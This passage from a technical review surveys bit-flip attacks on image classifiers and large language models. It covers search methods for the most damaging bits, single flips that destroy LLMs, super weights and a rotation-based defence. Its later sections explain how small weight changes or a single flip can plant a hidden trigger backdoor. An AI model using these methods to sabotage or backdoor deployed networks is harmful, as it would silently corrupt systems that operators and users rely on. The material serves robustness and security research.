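The protection doesn't extend to the biases and other small groups of parameters that software keeps at 32 bits. Abumandour and colleagues flipped single random bits in six quantised image classifiers and measured the squared change in the output scores. That change was between 65 and 12,000 times as large for a flip in a typical group of biases as for a flip in a typical group of 8-bit weights. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the median flip in the 32-bit parameters lowered accuracy by 75 points, while the median flip in the 8-bit weights didn't lower it at all.

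A bias is dangerous because the network adds it to every output of a channel (one of the parallel feature maps that a layer produces), on every image. Each bias has 32 bits, and flipping one high bit can push the whole channel to its maximum or minimum. But 8-bit weights hold between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits in these six networks, so random flips across the network seldom hit a bias. An average over random flips therefore hides a small part of the network that is very easy to break.

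### Searching for the worst bits

There are about 10⁹⁴ ways to choose 13 bits from the 93 million in ResNet-18's weights, so nobody can try them all. Rakin and colleagues instead build the set one flip at a time, using a method they call progressive bit search.

To choose a bit to flip, the attacker first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each bit. This is the weight's gradient multiplied by the quantization scale and the bit's place value, so the top bit of a sensitive weight ranks highest. A bit that is already 1 can only be changed to 0, so flipping it helps the attacker only if that change raises the loss. Within each layer, the attacker tries the flip with the largest estimated damage, records the actual loss, and undoes the flip. The attacker then keeps the flip that raised the loss most across all layers and repeats the search with new gradients.

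A network with three weights can show why the attack needs both the test and the repetition. Each weight is a 4-bit integer, with bits worth −8, 4, 2 and 1. The first layer multiplies the inputs 2 and 1 by the weights a and b, adds the products and applies ReLU. The second layer multiplies the result by c. With a = 1, b = 1 and c = 3, the first layer gives 3 and the final score is 9. A positive score means "cat", the correct label, and we let the loss rise by one for every point the score falls.

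| Round | Candidate flip | Estimated fall in score | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First layer: a from 1 to −7 | 48 | 9 |
| 1 | Second layer: c from 3 to −5 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | First layer: a from 1 to 5 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | Second layer: c from −5 to −7 | 6 | 6 |

In the first round, changing a looks best by gradient. But this makes the first layer's sum negative, so ReLU replaces it with zero and the score falls only to zero. Changing c takes the score from 9 to −15, so the search keeps that flip.

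In the second round, c is negative, so a larger a lowers the score. Raising a from 1 to 5 takes the score to −55. In the first round, the same flip would have raised the score from 9 to 33 and made the network more confident of the right answer. Flipping a bit can be harmless or even helpful on its own but destructive after another flip, so a list of each bit's separate effect wouldn't be enough.

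### What the search found

Rakin and colleagues ran the search on four ImageNet classifiers with 8-bit weights. The search used 256 images, with each network's original outputs as the targets, so the attacker didn't need the true labels. The researchers counted the flips needed to bring accuracy below 0.2%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

| Network | Bits storing the weights | Accuracy before (%) | Flips needed (median of five runs) |
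|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.1 | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 69.5 | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.1 | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.8 | 11 |

For ResNet-18, that is about one bit in seven million. ResNet-50 has more than twice as many bits and needed two fewer flips, so larger size gave no protection among these three ResNets. The search fixes each flip before looking for the next, so a smaller set of flips may exist, and these figures are upper limits on the number an attacker needs.

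The attack lowers accuracy to chance but no further, because the same damaged weights process every image, whereas an adversarial input can be tailored to one. A network that gives nearly the same answer to every image is still sometimes correct.

Storing the weights in fewer bits didn't clearly help either. On CIFAR-10, the median number of flips needed to bring accuracy below 11% was 10 for an 8-bit ResNet-20 and 7 for a 4-bit one. For ResNet-56, it was 18 with 8 bits and 21 with 4. This may be because the worst flip moves a weight by about the size of the layer's largest weight at either precision. With four bits, for example, the largest weight is 7 steps, and flipping the top bit moves a weight by 8.

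The position of the flips mattered more in some networks than in others. In a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, 20 flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, while 20 in the last layer left it at 85%. Rakin and colleagues attribute this difference to early errors growing as they pass through later layers. They warn that this explanation may be too simple, because the search spread its flips fairly evenly across ResNets, which have shortcut connections that carry signals past some layers.

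### Choosing weights by size alone

Progressive bit search needs sample images and many runs of the network. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv's *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) describes Deep Neural Lesion, an attack designed to use neither. It reverses the signs of the weights with the largest absolute values in a network's first ten layers. In convolutional image classifiers, it changes at most one weight in each kernel, the small grid of weights that a convolution moves across the image.

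They tested this rule on 48 ImageNet classifiers. After ten sign flips, more than 40 of them lost over 60% of their original accuracy. After just one, a ShuffleNet, a small classifier designed for phones, lost 93.9% of its accuracy, and a vision transformer lost 97.2%. Random sign flips did far less damage. Many of the networks had almost the same accuracy after 100,000 random flips, although 16 lost at least half of theirs.

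The rule didn't break every network. After ten flips, ConvNeXt-Base had lost 28% of its accuracy and ResNet-152 had lost 32%. EfficientNet-B4 had lost only 9.4% after nine flips, but 97.8% after the tenth. The results for ResNet-50 are inconsistent. The paper reports a 99.7% loss after eight flips in a comparison with other attacks, but a 51.9% loss after ten in the full results. Its best-known figure, a 99.8% loss after two flips in ResNet-50, comes from a stronger version of the attack that runs the network once on random noise and also uses the gradient.

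Choosing weights by size alone isn't enough. In ShuffleNet, the largest weights are in the later layers, and flipping the five largest in the whole network reduced its accuracy by only 0.4%. The early layers of an image classifier detect simple features such as edges, and all the later layers depend on their output.

The attack is also limited to one flip per kernel because a second flip in the same kernel can undo the damage from the first. Suppose an edge detector multiplies two neighbouring pixels by 1 and −1 and adds the products. On a plain surface, where both pixels have a brightness of 100, it gives 0. Reversing the sign of the first weight changes this to −200, a strong signal where there is no edge. Reversing the sign of the second weight as well returns the output to 0, and the kernel detects edges again, but with light and dark exchanged. In MobileNetV3-Large, two flips removed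 81% of the model's accuracy. A third flip in the same kernel reduced that drop to 47%, while a third in a different kernel increased it to 94%.

Galil and colleagues justify the preference for large weights with the same second-order expansion that explains damage at a minimum of the loss. Reversing the sign of a weight θ changes it by −2θ. If the gradient is near zero and we ignore interactions between weights, the loss rises by

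½(2θ)²h = 2θ²h

where h is the curvature of the loss along that weight. If h is about the same throughout a layer, the largest weight is the best target. Engineers use this reasoning the other way round when they shrink networks by deleting the smallest weights. Deleting a weight changes it by −θ and raises the loss by ½θ²h, a quarter as much as reversing it.

This argument justifies trying the rule, but it is weak proof that the rule should work. The expansion describes small perturbations, and reversing the sign of one of a layer's largest weights is a large change. The formula also doesn't explain why early layers are better targets. Galil and colleagues base that choice mainly on attacks against different layers of the same 48 classifiers, so the results on those classifiers may somewhat overstate how well the rule works. Still, when they applied it to versions of three of the architectures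 trained on four other image collections, five flips reduced the accuracy of every version by at least 85%.

The results also contradict Hong and colleagues, who concluded that sign flips can't do serious damage because they change a typical weight by at most two. They had tested sign bits only in their small digit classifiers, and tested only exponent bits in larger networks. In the ShuffleNet and the vision transformer, one flipped weight does nearly all the damage, even though its new value is within its layer's original range. Limiting the range of weights prevents extreme values, but it doesn't stop the network from depending heavily on a few weights.

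### What it means that so crude a rule works

A rule that picks which bits to flip without running the network can still succeed, which suggests that much of the vulnerability comes from a common arrangement in which a few large weights near the input affect everything computed after them. A gradient search could in principle succeed by finding bits that are harmful only because of a coincidence in one network's exact weights, but the rule could find such bits only by luck.

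A second experiment supports this. Galil and colleagues used their ranking to choose weights to protect, then ran progressive bit search on the rest. Without protection, ResNet-50 lost an average of 94% of its accuracy after up to ten flips. Protecting 250 weights, about 0.001% of the total, reduced the loss to 39%, and protecting 1% reduced it to 1.3%. The gradient search had evidently relied on much the same weights as their crude ranking. MobileNet-V2, however, still lost 44% of its accuracy with 1% of its weights protected, so a ranking by size must put some of its dangerous weights too low.

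So an attacker can do far more damage than random flips without perfect knowledge. The magnitude rule does this without the loss or the gradient, by using the structure of the network. Accidental faults could also depend on that structure. If a fault struck large early weights more often than others, results from uniformly random flips would badly understate the risk.

### Few changes are not small changes

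A bit-flip attack changes very few weights, but it may change each of them greatly. Suppose 13 flips in ResNet-18 each move a weight by 0.5. A perturbation of the same Euclidean length, spread evenly over the network's 11.7 million weights, would move each by only about 0.0005.

A network can be sensitive to a small change in every weight without being sensitive to a sign reversal in one weight, and vice versa. Suppose a unit adds up 10,000 inputs of 1, each with a weight of 0.01, so that its output is 100. Reversing the sign of one weight lowers the output by only 0.02, but lowering every weight by 0.001 lowers it by 10. A unit with a single input of 1 and a weight of 100 also has an output of 100. Lowering that weight by 0.001 barely changes the output, but reversing its sign changes the output to −100.

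Bit-flip attacks show the second kind of dependence, on single weights. They provide much less evidence about how the loss changes when every weight moves slightly, because a flip changes one weight by a large amount, often too far for the gradient to predict the effect. Even in the three-weight network, the gradient overestimated the effect of one flip fivefold. Sun and colleagues had to measure the two kinds of sensitivity separately in their ImageNet classifier, and they found both.

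A step of gradient descent usually changes many weights by small amounts, whereas a bit flip can change one weight by a large amount and leave the others alone. A single flip can therefore ruin a classifier even if no ordinary training run would ever bring it to that state.

If weight space seems benign only because nobody has searched it for harmful changes, a competent search should find serious harm within a small budget in almost any network. The results on image classifiers largely fit this prediction when the budget is counted in bits. But a few flipped bits can move several weights across their entire range, and someone who thinks weight space is benign can fairly reply that the resulting network isn't near the trained one in the sense that matters for training. Bit flips can't settle this disagreement, because it concerns small changes spread over many weights.

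## Does the size of a large language model protect it against flipped bits?

A large language model has hundreds of times as many weights as the image classifiers above. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that engineers can delete 30–50% of a pretrained transformer's weights without retraining it. This redundancy might also protect the model against a few flipped bits.

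But engineers delete the weights that seem to matter least. Their success leaves open whether a few of the remaining weights are indispensable.

### Three flips, then one

In *AttentionBreaker*, Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) looked for such weights with GenBFA, an evolutionary search that keeps the most damaging sets of flips and varies them to produce new ones. One target was an 8-bit version of LLaMA 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights. Flipping three of its roughly 64 billion bits lowered its accuracy from 67.3% to 0% on the astronomy questions in MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions covering 57 subjects. A 4-bit version of the model needed 28 flips.

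*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) needed only one flipped bit. It also required the flipped weight to stay within its layer's original range, so that a check for extreme values would miss it. As in progressive bit search, it used the gradient to score possible flips, then tested each of the 100 highest-scoring ones.

In 16-bit floating point, a single bit flip cut MMLU accuracy to 0% in all seven models tested, which had 1.7 to 14 billion weights and original scores of 53% to 77%. After the models were converted to 8 bits, with flips allowed only in the 8-bit weights, one flip still cut accuracy to 8% or less in six of the seven. The other, Gemma3-12B, took five flips to fall to 4%.

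Guo and colleagues report the best of three runs, and they chose each flip using the same 100 questions on which they scored it. These choices could exaggerate a small effect, but they can't explain a fall in accuracy from 70% to zero. Flips found with MMLU also damaged performance on other tasks, reducing two of the models to 0% on sentiment classification and mathematics problems, and to 32% and 41% on easy science questions.

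A search limited to one kind of bit can make a fragile model look robust. Almalky and colleagues flipped 500 sign bits in Qwen-1.8B, stored in 32-bit floating point, and it still classified sentiment with 94% accuracy. This suggested that language models tolerate bit-flip attacks, but Guo and colleagues later reduced the same model's accuracy to 0% with one flip. Reversing the sign of a small weight leaves it small, whereas flipping an exponent bit can turn a weight of about 0.002 into 0.5.

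Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, claim that one flip in compressed Qwen and DeepSeek models can cause factual errors, poor reasoning or threats against humanity. They report in the abstract that accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0%, but they don't connect this figure to a particular model or benchmark in the main experiments. They also describe flips in units of 500 in the set-up, so it is unclear which results come from a single flip. Guo and colleagues provide much better evidence that one flip can be enough.

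### When is a language model destroyed?

Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, compared five ways of choosing which bits to flip. They took 64 candidate bits from each method, converted the affected weight matrix to 8-bit precision, and tested every flip separately.

One of their measures was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words that would make the next word as hard to predict. The three undamaged models had perplexities between 8 and 14. The table shows how many of the 64 flips raised perplexity to at least 1,000, at which point a model has lost most of its ability to predict text.

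| Method of choosing bits | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Neural Lesion (largest early weights) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Deep Neural Lesion with one pass on random input | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GDF (uses unusually large activations) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AttentionBreaker | 61 | 48 | 0 |
| Progressive bit search | 2 | 6 | 3 |

Choosing which bits to flip by the size of their weights ruined many image classifiers after a few flips, but it found almost no damaging flips in Llama-2-7B. Progressive bit search also did poorly in that model, partly because it chooses flips for their combined damage.

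Accuracy is a confusing measure of the same damage. Of the 64 AttentionBreaker flips, 62 cut Mistral-7B's MMLU accuracy by at least half, but only one did so in Llama-2-7B. This is largely because Mistral-7B started at 64.1% and Llama-2-7B at 47.1%. Falling to 25%, the score from guessing, is a 61% drop for Mistral-7B but only a 47% drop for Llama-2-7B.

With 60 of these flips, Llama-2-7B's most likely output was something other than A, B, C or D on at least 90% of the questions. Its accuracy stayed near 25%, so the scoring must have compared only the probabilities of the four letters. A model scored this way can still get about 25% after it has stopped producing sensible text. Guo and colleagues compare the model's actual output with the right answer, so a broken model can score 0% on their test.

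Flips can also cause smaller changes in behaviour that barely affect accuracy. At least 14 of the progressive-bit-search flips made Llama-2-7B give the same output on more than half of the questions but reduced its accuracy by less than a tenth.

Wang and colleagues then tried the same flips, without a new search, in nine vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Developers build such models by connecting an image encoder to an existing language model and training them together. All 64 AttentionBreaker flips cut accuracy by at least half in the three models built on Llama-2-7B, as did 62 or 63 in the three built on Mistral-7B. The questions had open-ended answers, so guessing didn't raise the scores. The weak points evidently survived whatever further training the language models had received.

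### Why can one weight matter so much?

A transformer passes signals called activations from layer to layer along parallel channels. A few channels carry far larger activations than the rest, and Subramanian and colleagues report that earlier researchers found these channels in the same positions regardless of the input.

A linear layer multiplies each incoming activation x by a weight and adds up the products, so an error Δw in that weight changes the sum by xΔw. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) examined a layer of OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million weights, and found that one channel reached an activation of about 6 while the surrounding channels mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. At that peak, a weight error changes the layer's output about 30 times as much as the same error would on a channel with an activation of 0.2.

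Liu and Chen also found that flipping a single bit could destroy each of three 8-bit models. Inverting the top bit of one weight raised perplexity from 25 to 2,480 in OPT-125M, from 5.2 to 21,800 in Llama-2-7B, and from 6.1 to 428,000 in Qwen2.5-7B. In the two larger models, the weight multiplied the channel with the largest peak activation in its layer. In OPT-125M, it multiplied the channel with the second-largest peak out of 768.

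However, large activations alone don't identify dangerous weights. GDF uses them to choose its targets, but in Wang and colleagues' comparison it found only one flip in each 7B model that raised perplexity to 1,000. It searched a single block of each model, so it may have missed others elsewhere.

Some weights matter because they help create the large activations. In 2024, Yu and colleagues reported that deleting one such weight, which they called a super weight, could raise perplexity by orders of magnitude. They found super weights in the down projection, a matrix near the end of a transformer layer.

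Flipping a single bit can have nearly the same effect as deleting a weight. When a super weight is the largest positive weight in its group, flipping its top bit changes the stored value from 127 to −1, which is almost zero on that scale.

Guo and colleagues found many of their most damaging flips in down projection matrices. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, these flips were concentrated in the down projection of layer 1. Protecting that matrix alone would not have been enough, because when the researchers excluded it from the search, they still found 18 flips that could each ruin the model, mostly in the down projection of layer 0.

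Later work partly confirms the finding about super weights. Subramanian and colleagues set the known super weights to zero in five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all of them. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on easy science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. They also ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B and found nine weight positions that produced the largest activation spikes in every sample. An attacker who knew these positions wouldn't need to tailor the flips to particular inputs.

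In five other models, deleting the chosen weights had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal, but they chose these weights by magnitude instead of looking for activation spikes. One of the five models was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Guo and colleagues destroyed with a single bit flip. The negative result therefore shows that magnitude is a poor way to find critical weights, but it doesn't settle whether these models have any.

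They also trained only the largest weights of the two OLMo models, with the rest frozen. Training just 100 of them reduced OLMo-1B's accuracy on the science questions from 60.65% to 25.3%, about the level of guessing, even though the training loss fell. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down projections instead raised its accuracy to 64.18%. Gradient updates that lower the training loss can therefore severely damage a model when they change only its most sensitive weights.

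### Rare failures under random faults

Liu and Chen also flipped bits at random, giving each bit in OPT-125M's 8-bit linear layers a 0.0003 chance of flipping, and repeated the experiment with 500 random seeds. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst.

Each trial flipped about 200,000 bits, and most trials did not end in collapse, which is good evidence of redundancy. But when Liu and Chen examined the flipped bits in some of the failed trials, they found individual bits that could cause a catastrophic failure alone.

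If each failure came from one critical bit acting alone, a 5.2% failure rate would imply around 180 critical bits, or about one in four million.

Liu and Chen then ran 1,000 trials on each of four other models at the same error rate. In Llama-2-7B, each trial flipped about 15.5 million bits, yet only one trial raised perplexity above 100. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has a similar number of weights, 34 trials did, and the highest perplexity was 32,500.

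### Removing the weak points by changing coordinates

If a few large activations cause the problem, one remedy is to spread each of them over many channels. Liu and Chen do this by rotating the activations and making the matching change to the weights, so that the network still computes the same function. For activations x, a weight matrix W and a rotation Q,

xW = (xQ)(QᵀW)

because QQᵀ is the identity. Software can calculate the new weights QᵀW in advance, and only the activations need rotating while the model runs.

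Suppose a unit has activations (10, 0) and weights (0.3, 0.5), so its output is 3. A suitable transformation changes the activations to about (7.07, 7.07) and the weights to about (0.566, −0.141), and the output is still 3. An error of 1 in the first weight would change the output by 10 before the transformation and by about 7.07 after it. If the transformation spread the activation of 10 evenly over 4,096 channels, each would carry 10/√4,096, or about 0.16, and the same error would change the output by that amount.

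Liu and Chen's method, Rotated Robustness, doesn't guarantee that every activation becomes small, because real layers have many active channels and their contributions can add up after the rotation. Rounding the rotated weights back to 8 bits also changes the function slightly. To save computation, the method spreads the channels with the largest activations most widely and mixes the others less.

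After rotation, none of the four models in the 1,000 random-fault trials failed, and Qwen2.5-7B's worst perplexity fell from 32,500 to 8.43. Liu and Chen also ran a new progressive bit search on the rotated weights of eight models with 125 million to 14 billion weights. Without a defence, all eight had passed a perplexity of 100 within 2 to 18 flips. After rotation, six stayed below that level for all 100 flips, while OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B crossed it after 79 and 99 flips.

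A control experiment supports the explanation based on large activations. Liu and Chen kept the amount of mixing the same but chose the channels to mix at random instead of by activation size. After 100 chosen flips, Llama-2-7B's perplexity was 181,000 with the random choice, compared with 5.31 when channels were chosen by activation size.

The special design mattered less in larger models. In the five models with at least a billion weights, it did only about as well as an existing method based on a Hadamard transform, developed to make quantisation more accurate. With the existing method, the three smaller models crossed the threshold after 40, 43 and 80 flips. This fits the original idea that extra weights provide protection, as long as the network doesn't route too much through a few channels. But the evidence is limited because the models come from several families and the experiment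 stopped at 100 flips.

Harmful weight changes still exist after rotation. Rotation preserves the Euclidean length of every weight perturbation, so a harmful change to the original matrix has a counterpart of the same length in the rotated matrix. Liu and Chen constructed that counterpart for the single bit flip that destroyed Llama-2-7B. It required changing 12,197 bits across 4,095 weights and raised perplexity to 29,400.

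Rotation protects a model when the attacker is limited by the number of bits flipped, but makes no difference when the limit is on the Euclidean length of the weight change. The one-bit weakness therefore depends on how the stored weights represent the function.

The defence covers the linear layers but not the normalisation weights, the word embeddings or the scale factors for the 8-bit weights. In four models, it slowed prompt processing by 5.2% to 14.1% and token generation by 0.5% to 9.8%.

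### Does fragility grow or shrink with size?

Guo and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, so theirs is the most useful series within one family. They counted the single flips that could each push MMLU accuracy below 25%. The last column covers the 8-bit model together with the parameters its software keeps in 16 bits.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Critical flips, 16-bit model | Critical flips, 8-bit weights only | Critical flips, 8-bit model and its 16-bit parameters |
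|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53 | 53 | 2 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69 | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70 | 38 | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77 | 40 | 2 | 2 |

The 16-bit results show no steady trend. In the last column, the smallest model has by far the most critical flips, but the other three hardly differ. The search tested only the 100 highest-scoring candidates, so these counts are not estimates of the total number of critical bits. The counts also vary between experiments. Guo and colleagues report 4 critical flips in one comparison and 39 in another for what they describe as the same Llama 3.1 8B Instruct model in the same mixed format. An attacker needs only one critical flip, and every Qwen3 model had at least two in each format.

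Yan and colleagues found that larger models were more robust. After 5,000 flips, accuracy was 4.8% in a model with 1.5 billion weights and 58.4% in one with 70 billion. But if both models use the same number format, 5,000 flips affect nearly 47 times as large a share of the smaller model's bits. A larger model may withstand a fixed number of errors better simply because a smaller share of its bits is flipped.

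Liu and Chen used a fixed error rate per bit, and in their trials the larger model instead failed more often. Qwen2.5-0.5B failed in 0.2% of the trials and Qwen2.5-7B in 3.4%. If one critical bit causes each failure, as assumed for OPT-125M, these rates imply about 7 critical bits in the smaller model and 115 in the larger. The larger model has 18 times as many bits, so roughly one bit in 450 million would be critical in both. With a fixed *number* of random flips, the two models would then be about equally likely to fail. However, the estimate for the smaller model is based on only two failures, so its true failure rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

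A model's family can matter more than its size. Gemma-2-2B was the smallest of Wang and colleagues' three language models and the least fragile overall. Another Gemma model, Gemma3-12B, was the only one of Guo and colleagues' seven models in which no single flip of an 8-bit weight brought MMLU accuracy below 25%. Wang and colleagues suggest that differences in activation outliers may partly explain Gemma-2-2B's resistance, but they didn't test this.

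None of these papers isolates the effect of size. Doing so would require models with the same architecture, training method and number format, an equally thorough search at every size, and results for both a fixed number of flips and a fixed share of the bits. Yan and colleagues' largest model has 70 billion weights, but the clear demonstrations of single-flip failure stop at 14 billion. Up to that point, size alone has not prevented a single flip from destroying a model.

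## Can altered weights hijack a network while it still seems to work?

An operator will soon notice if a network's accuracy drops to chance, so an attacker may prefer to make it fail only on chosen inputs. *One bit Flip is All You Need* (2023) distinguishes two forms of this attack. A backdoor attack causes errors on any input that contains a trigger, while a sample-wise attack causes errors on particular inputs without modifying them. Both are harder than ruining the network's overall accuracy, because a weight change that produces the answer the attacker wants on one input usually affects other answers too.

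### Two losses and a budget

Garg and colleagues state the aim as a minimisation problem, and several later attacks use some version of it. If **w** is the trained weights and **a** the perturbation, the attacker looks for the **a** that minimises

L_attack(**w** + **a**) + λ L_ordinary(**w** + **a**)

while no weight moves by more than ε.

The first term measures how far the network is from giving the attacker's answer on the attacker's inputs. For a backdoor, these inputs are ordinary examples with the trigger added. A network that gave the attacker's answer to every input would also make this term small, so it isn't enough alone.

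The second term rules out that solution by measuring how far the altered network's answers on ordinary inputs are from the original network's. Garg and colleagues compare the altered network's answers with the original's instead of the correct ones, so the altered network should repeat even the original's mistakes.

The number λ sets how much priority the attacker gives to staying hidden. Garg and colleagues varied it from 0.001 to 1,000 on a small classifier of film reviews. Larger values brought accuracy closer to its original level but made the backdoor less reliable.

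Attackers who must keep each weight within an allowed range change the weights by gradient descent and, after every step, move any weight outside its range back to the nearest edge. In a bit-flip attack, the limit is on the number of flips, and the attacker usually picks them one at a time, as in progressive bit search.

The attack is easy if moving the weights in some direction lowers the first term without changing the second. A classifier with three weights is enough to illustrate this.

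### An input that ordinary data never uses

Suppose a classifier multiplies its three inputs by the weights (1, −1, 0) and adds the products to get a score. It outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The third input is always zero in ordinary data, like a corner pixel that is black in every photograph. The training set has one cat, (2, 1, 0), and one dog, (1, 3, 0).

The loss on an example with score s is ln(1 + e^(−ys)), where y is 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The cat's score is 1 and the dog's is −2, so their losses are 0.313 and 0.127, which average 0.220.

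We can compare raising the classifier's third weight from 0 to 10 with raising its first weight from 1 to 11.

| Input | Right answer | Original score | Score with third weight raised | Score with first weight raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | cat | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| (1, 3, 0) | dog | −2 | −2 | 8 |
| (1, 3, 1) | dog | −2 | 8 | 8 |
| Average training loss | | 0.220 | 0.220 | 4.000 |

Each perturbation raises one weight by 10 and makes the classifier call the dog (1, 3, 1) a cat. Raising the first weight also makes the classifier wrong about the ordinary dog and increases the training loss to 4, so it is a loss-raising direction. Raising the third weight is a loss-preserving direction. The third input is zero in all ordinary data, so the scores don't change and no test on that data can distinguish the altered classifier from the original.

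The gradient is also the same for both. The derivative of the loss with respect to the third weight is −yx₃/(1 + e^(ys)), which is zero because x₃ is zero in every training example. Every second derivative involving this weight also contains x₃, so the Hessian has an eigenvalue of zero in this direction, and the loss would appear perfectly flat there in a measurement of sharpness. Gradient descent on this data would never raise the weight to 10, but it also wouldn't lower the weight after an attacker had raised it.

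The attacker calculates the derivative with respect to the same weight of the same network, but with different data. On the input (1, 3, 1), with "cat" as the desired answer, the derivative is −0.88, so raising the weight lowers the attacker's loss.

Flatness therefore depends on the data as well as the network. Ghorbani and colleagues found that more than 99.99% of an image classifier's Hessian eigenvalues were close to zero, which means that ordinary images barely constrain the weights in a huge number of directions. A flat loss doesn't by itself make a direction harmless, though many of these directions may be useless to an attacker too, and a direction that is flat close to the trained weights may not stay flat further out.

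### A backdoor spread over all the weights

Garg and colleagues tried this on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The trigger was a 5-by-5 black patch in the bottom right corner of the image, and the target label was always "dog". About 10% of triggered images would get that label by chance.

| Largest change to any weight | ResNet-20, backdoor success (%) | ResNet-20, clean accuracy (%) | ResNet-56, backdoor success (%) | ResNet-56, clean accuracy (%) |
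|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | about 10 | 91.5 | about 10 | 93.3 |
| 0.002 | 18.1 | 86.8 | 75.4 | 89.3 |
| 0.005 | 90.6 | 87.3 | 99.9 | 92.0 |
| 0.01 | 99.8 | 89.8 | 100.0 | 92.2 |
| No limit | 100.0 | 90.2 | 100.0 | 92.9 |

Changing each weight in ResNet-56 by at most 0.005 created a nearly perfect backdoor and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. The perturbation vector's length was less than 6% of the original weight vector's.

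Clean accuracy is *lowest* under the tightest limit because the attacker can't find a perturbation that small that both hijacks the network and preserves its behavior on ordinary images. In the two-weight network at the start, the change that preserved the training output had to be about 40% longer than the one that didn't. The deeper network was easier to attack at 0.002, probably because it has more weights and each can change by the full limit. Its perturbation was 2.9% of the length of its weights, against 1.8% for ResNet-20.

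A chosen perturbation can also reduce accuracy much less than random noise does. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, random changes of 0.01 per weight cut a ResNet-34's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.3% to 75.1%. Garg and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.01 per weight when they added a backdoor to a ResNet-56, and its accuracy fell by about one point. The networks differ, and the search didn't have to change every weight by the full 0.01. Still, an attacker who can choose the direction of the changes can preserve accuracy on ordinary inputs as easily as destroy it.

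This attacker had a lot of data, though. Garg and colleagues used the full training set and added a triggered copy of every example.

### Hens into geese

In *T-BFA*, Rakin and colleagues tried to make a network mistake every member of one class for another without using a trigger. They used progressive bit search, but chose flips that lowered a targeted loss instead of raising the ordinary one. They ran the search with and without a second loss term for the other classes, so the effect of that term can be seen. The results below are for making networks with 8-bit weights classify ImageNet's hens as geese.

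| Network | Accuracy before (%) | Flips, hens only | Accuracy after (%) | Flips, with second term | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.2 | 17 | 32.1 | 27 | 59.5 |
| ResNet-34 | 75.5 | 9 | 23.7 | 40 | 58.3 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 13 | 1.2 | 45 | 34.0 |

In all six cases, the attacked network classified almost every hen as a goose. Adding the second term preserved much of the accuracy but required more bit flips. MobileNet-V2, which has by far the fewest weights, had the worst results. Rakin and colleagues suggest that a small network has too little capacity to meet both aims with a few flips.

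None of these networks would still seem to work normally. Only 50 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images show hens, so an attack that made a network misclassify every hen and nothing else should lower accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. ResNet-18 lost almost ten points, or about 4,900 images.

The reported 100% success rate is also weaker evidence than it seems. Rakin and colleagues used 25 of the hen images to find the bit flips and the other 25 to test them. If the true success rate were 90%, the network would still classify all 25 test images as geese in about 7% of such tests. On ImageNet, they attacked only this pair of classes.

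*T-BFA* tests many pairs of source and target classes on CIFAR-10, using 500 images for each pair. The attack made ResNet-20 classify more than 97% of source-class images as the target class, but accuracy on the other classes ranged from 31.3% to 88.3%, depending on the pair. When *T-BFA* compares this attack with earlier ones, it reports the highest of these accuracies, 88.3%.

### From hundreds of flips to one

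*TBT* (2019) was the first attack to insert a backdoor by flipping bits after deployment, and it needed hundreds of flips. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) cut this to between 12 and 20 in *ProFlip*. They attribute the reduction to a search that narrows first to one layer's weights or biases, then to a single value, and finally to its bits. *TBT* instead changed a preset number of weights in the last layer. Before the search, they chose units near the end of the network that favour the target class and made a square patch, covering about a tenth of the image, that drives those units to high values.

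They measured how often the patch worked before they changed any weights, and this figure deserves more attention than the number of flips.

| Network and images | Success of patch alone (%) | Flips | Success after flips (%) | Clean accuracy, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.0 | 12 | 97.9 | 93.1 → 90.3 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 84.6 | 16 | 94.8 | 89.7 → 88.1 |
| VGG-16, house numbers | 83.5 | 20 | 94.5 | 98.6 → 95.3 |
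| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 44.2 | 15 | 94.3 | 69.0 → 67.6 |

The patch alone fooled the two VGG-16 networks more than 80% of the time. The attack therefore combines an adversarial input with an adversarial weight change, and more of one can make up for less of the other. The CIFAR-10 ResNet needed 42 bit flips to reach 91% success with a patch covering 6% of the image, but only three to reach 97% with a patch covering 12%.

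In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of flips to one. They attacked image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights, including a vision transformer. Across four image collections, the backdoor worked on an average of 99.6% of triggered inputs, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.06%, compared with ten points for *T-BFA*.

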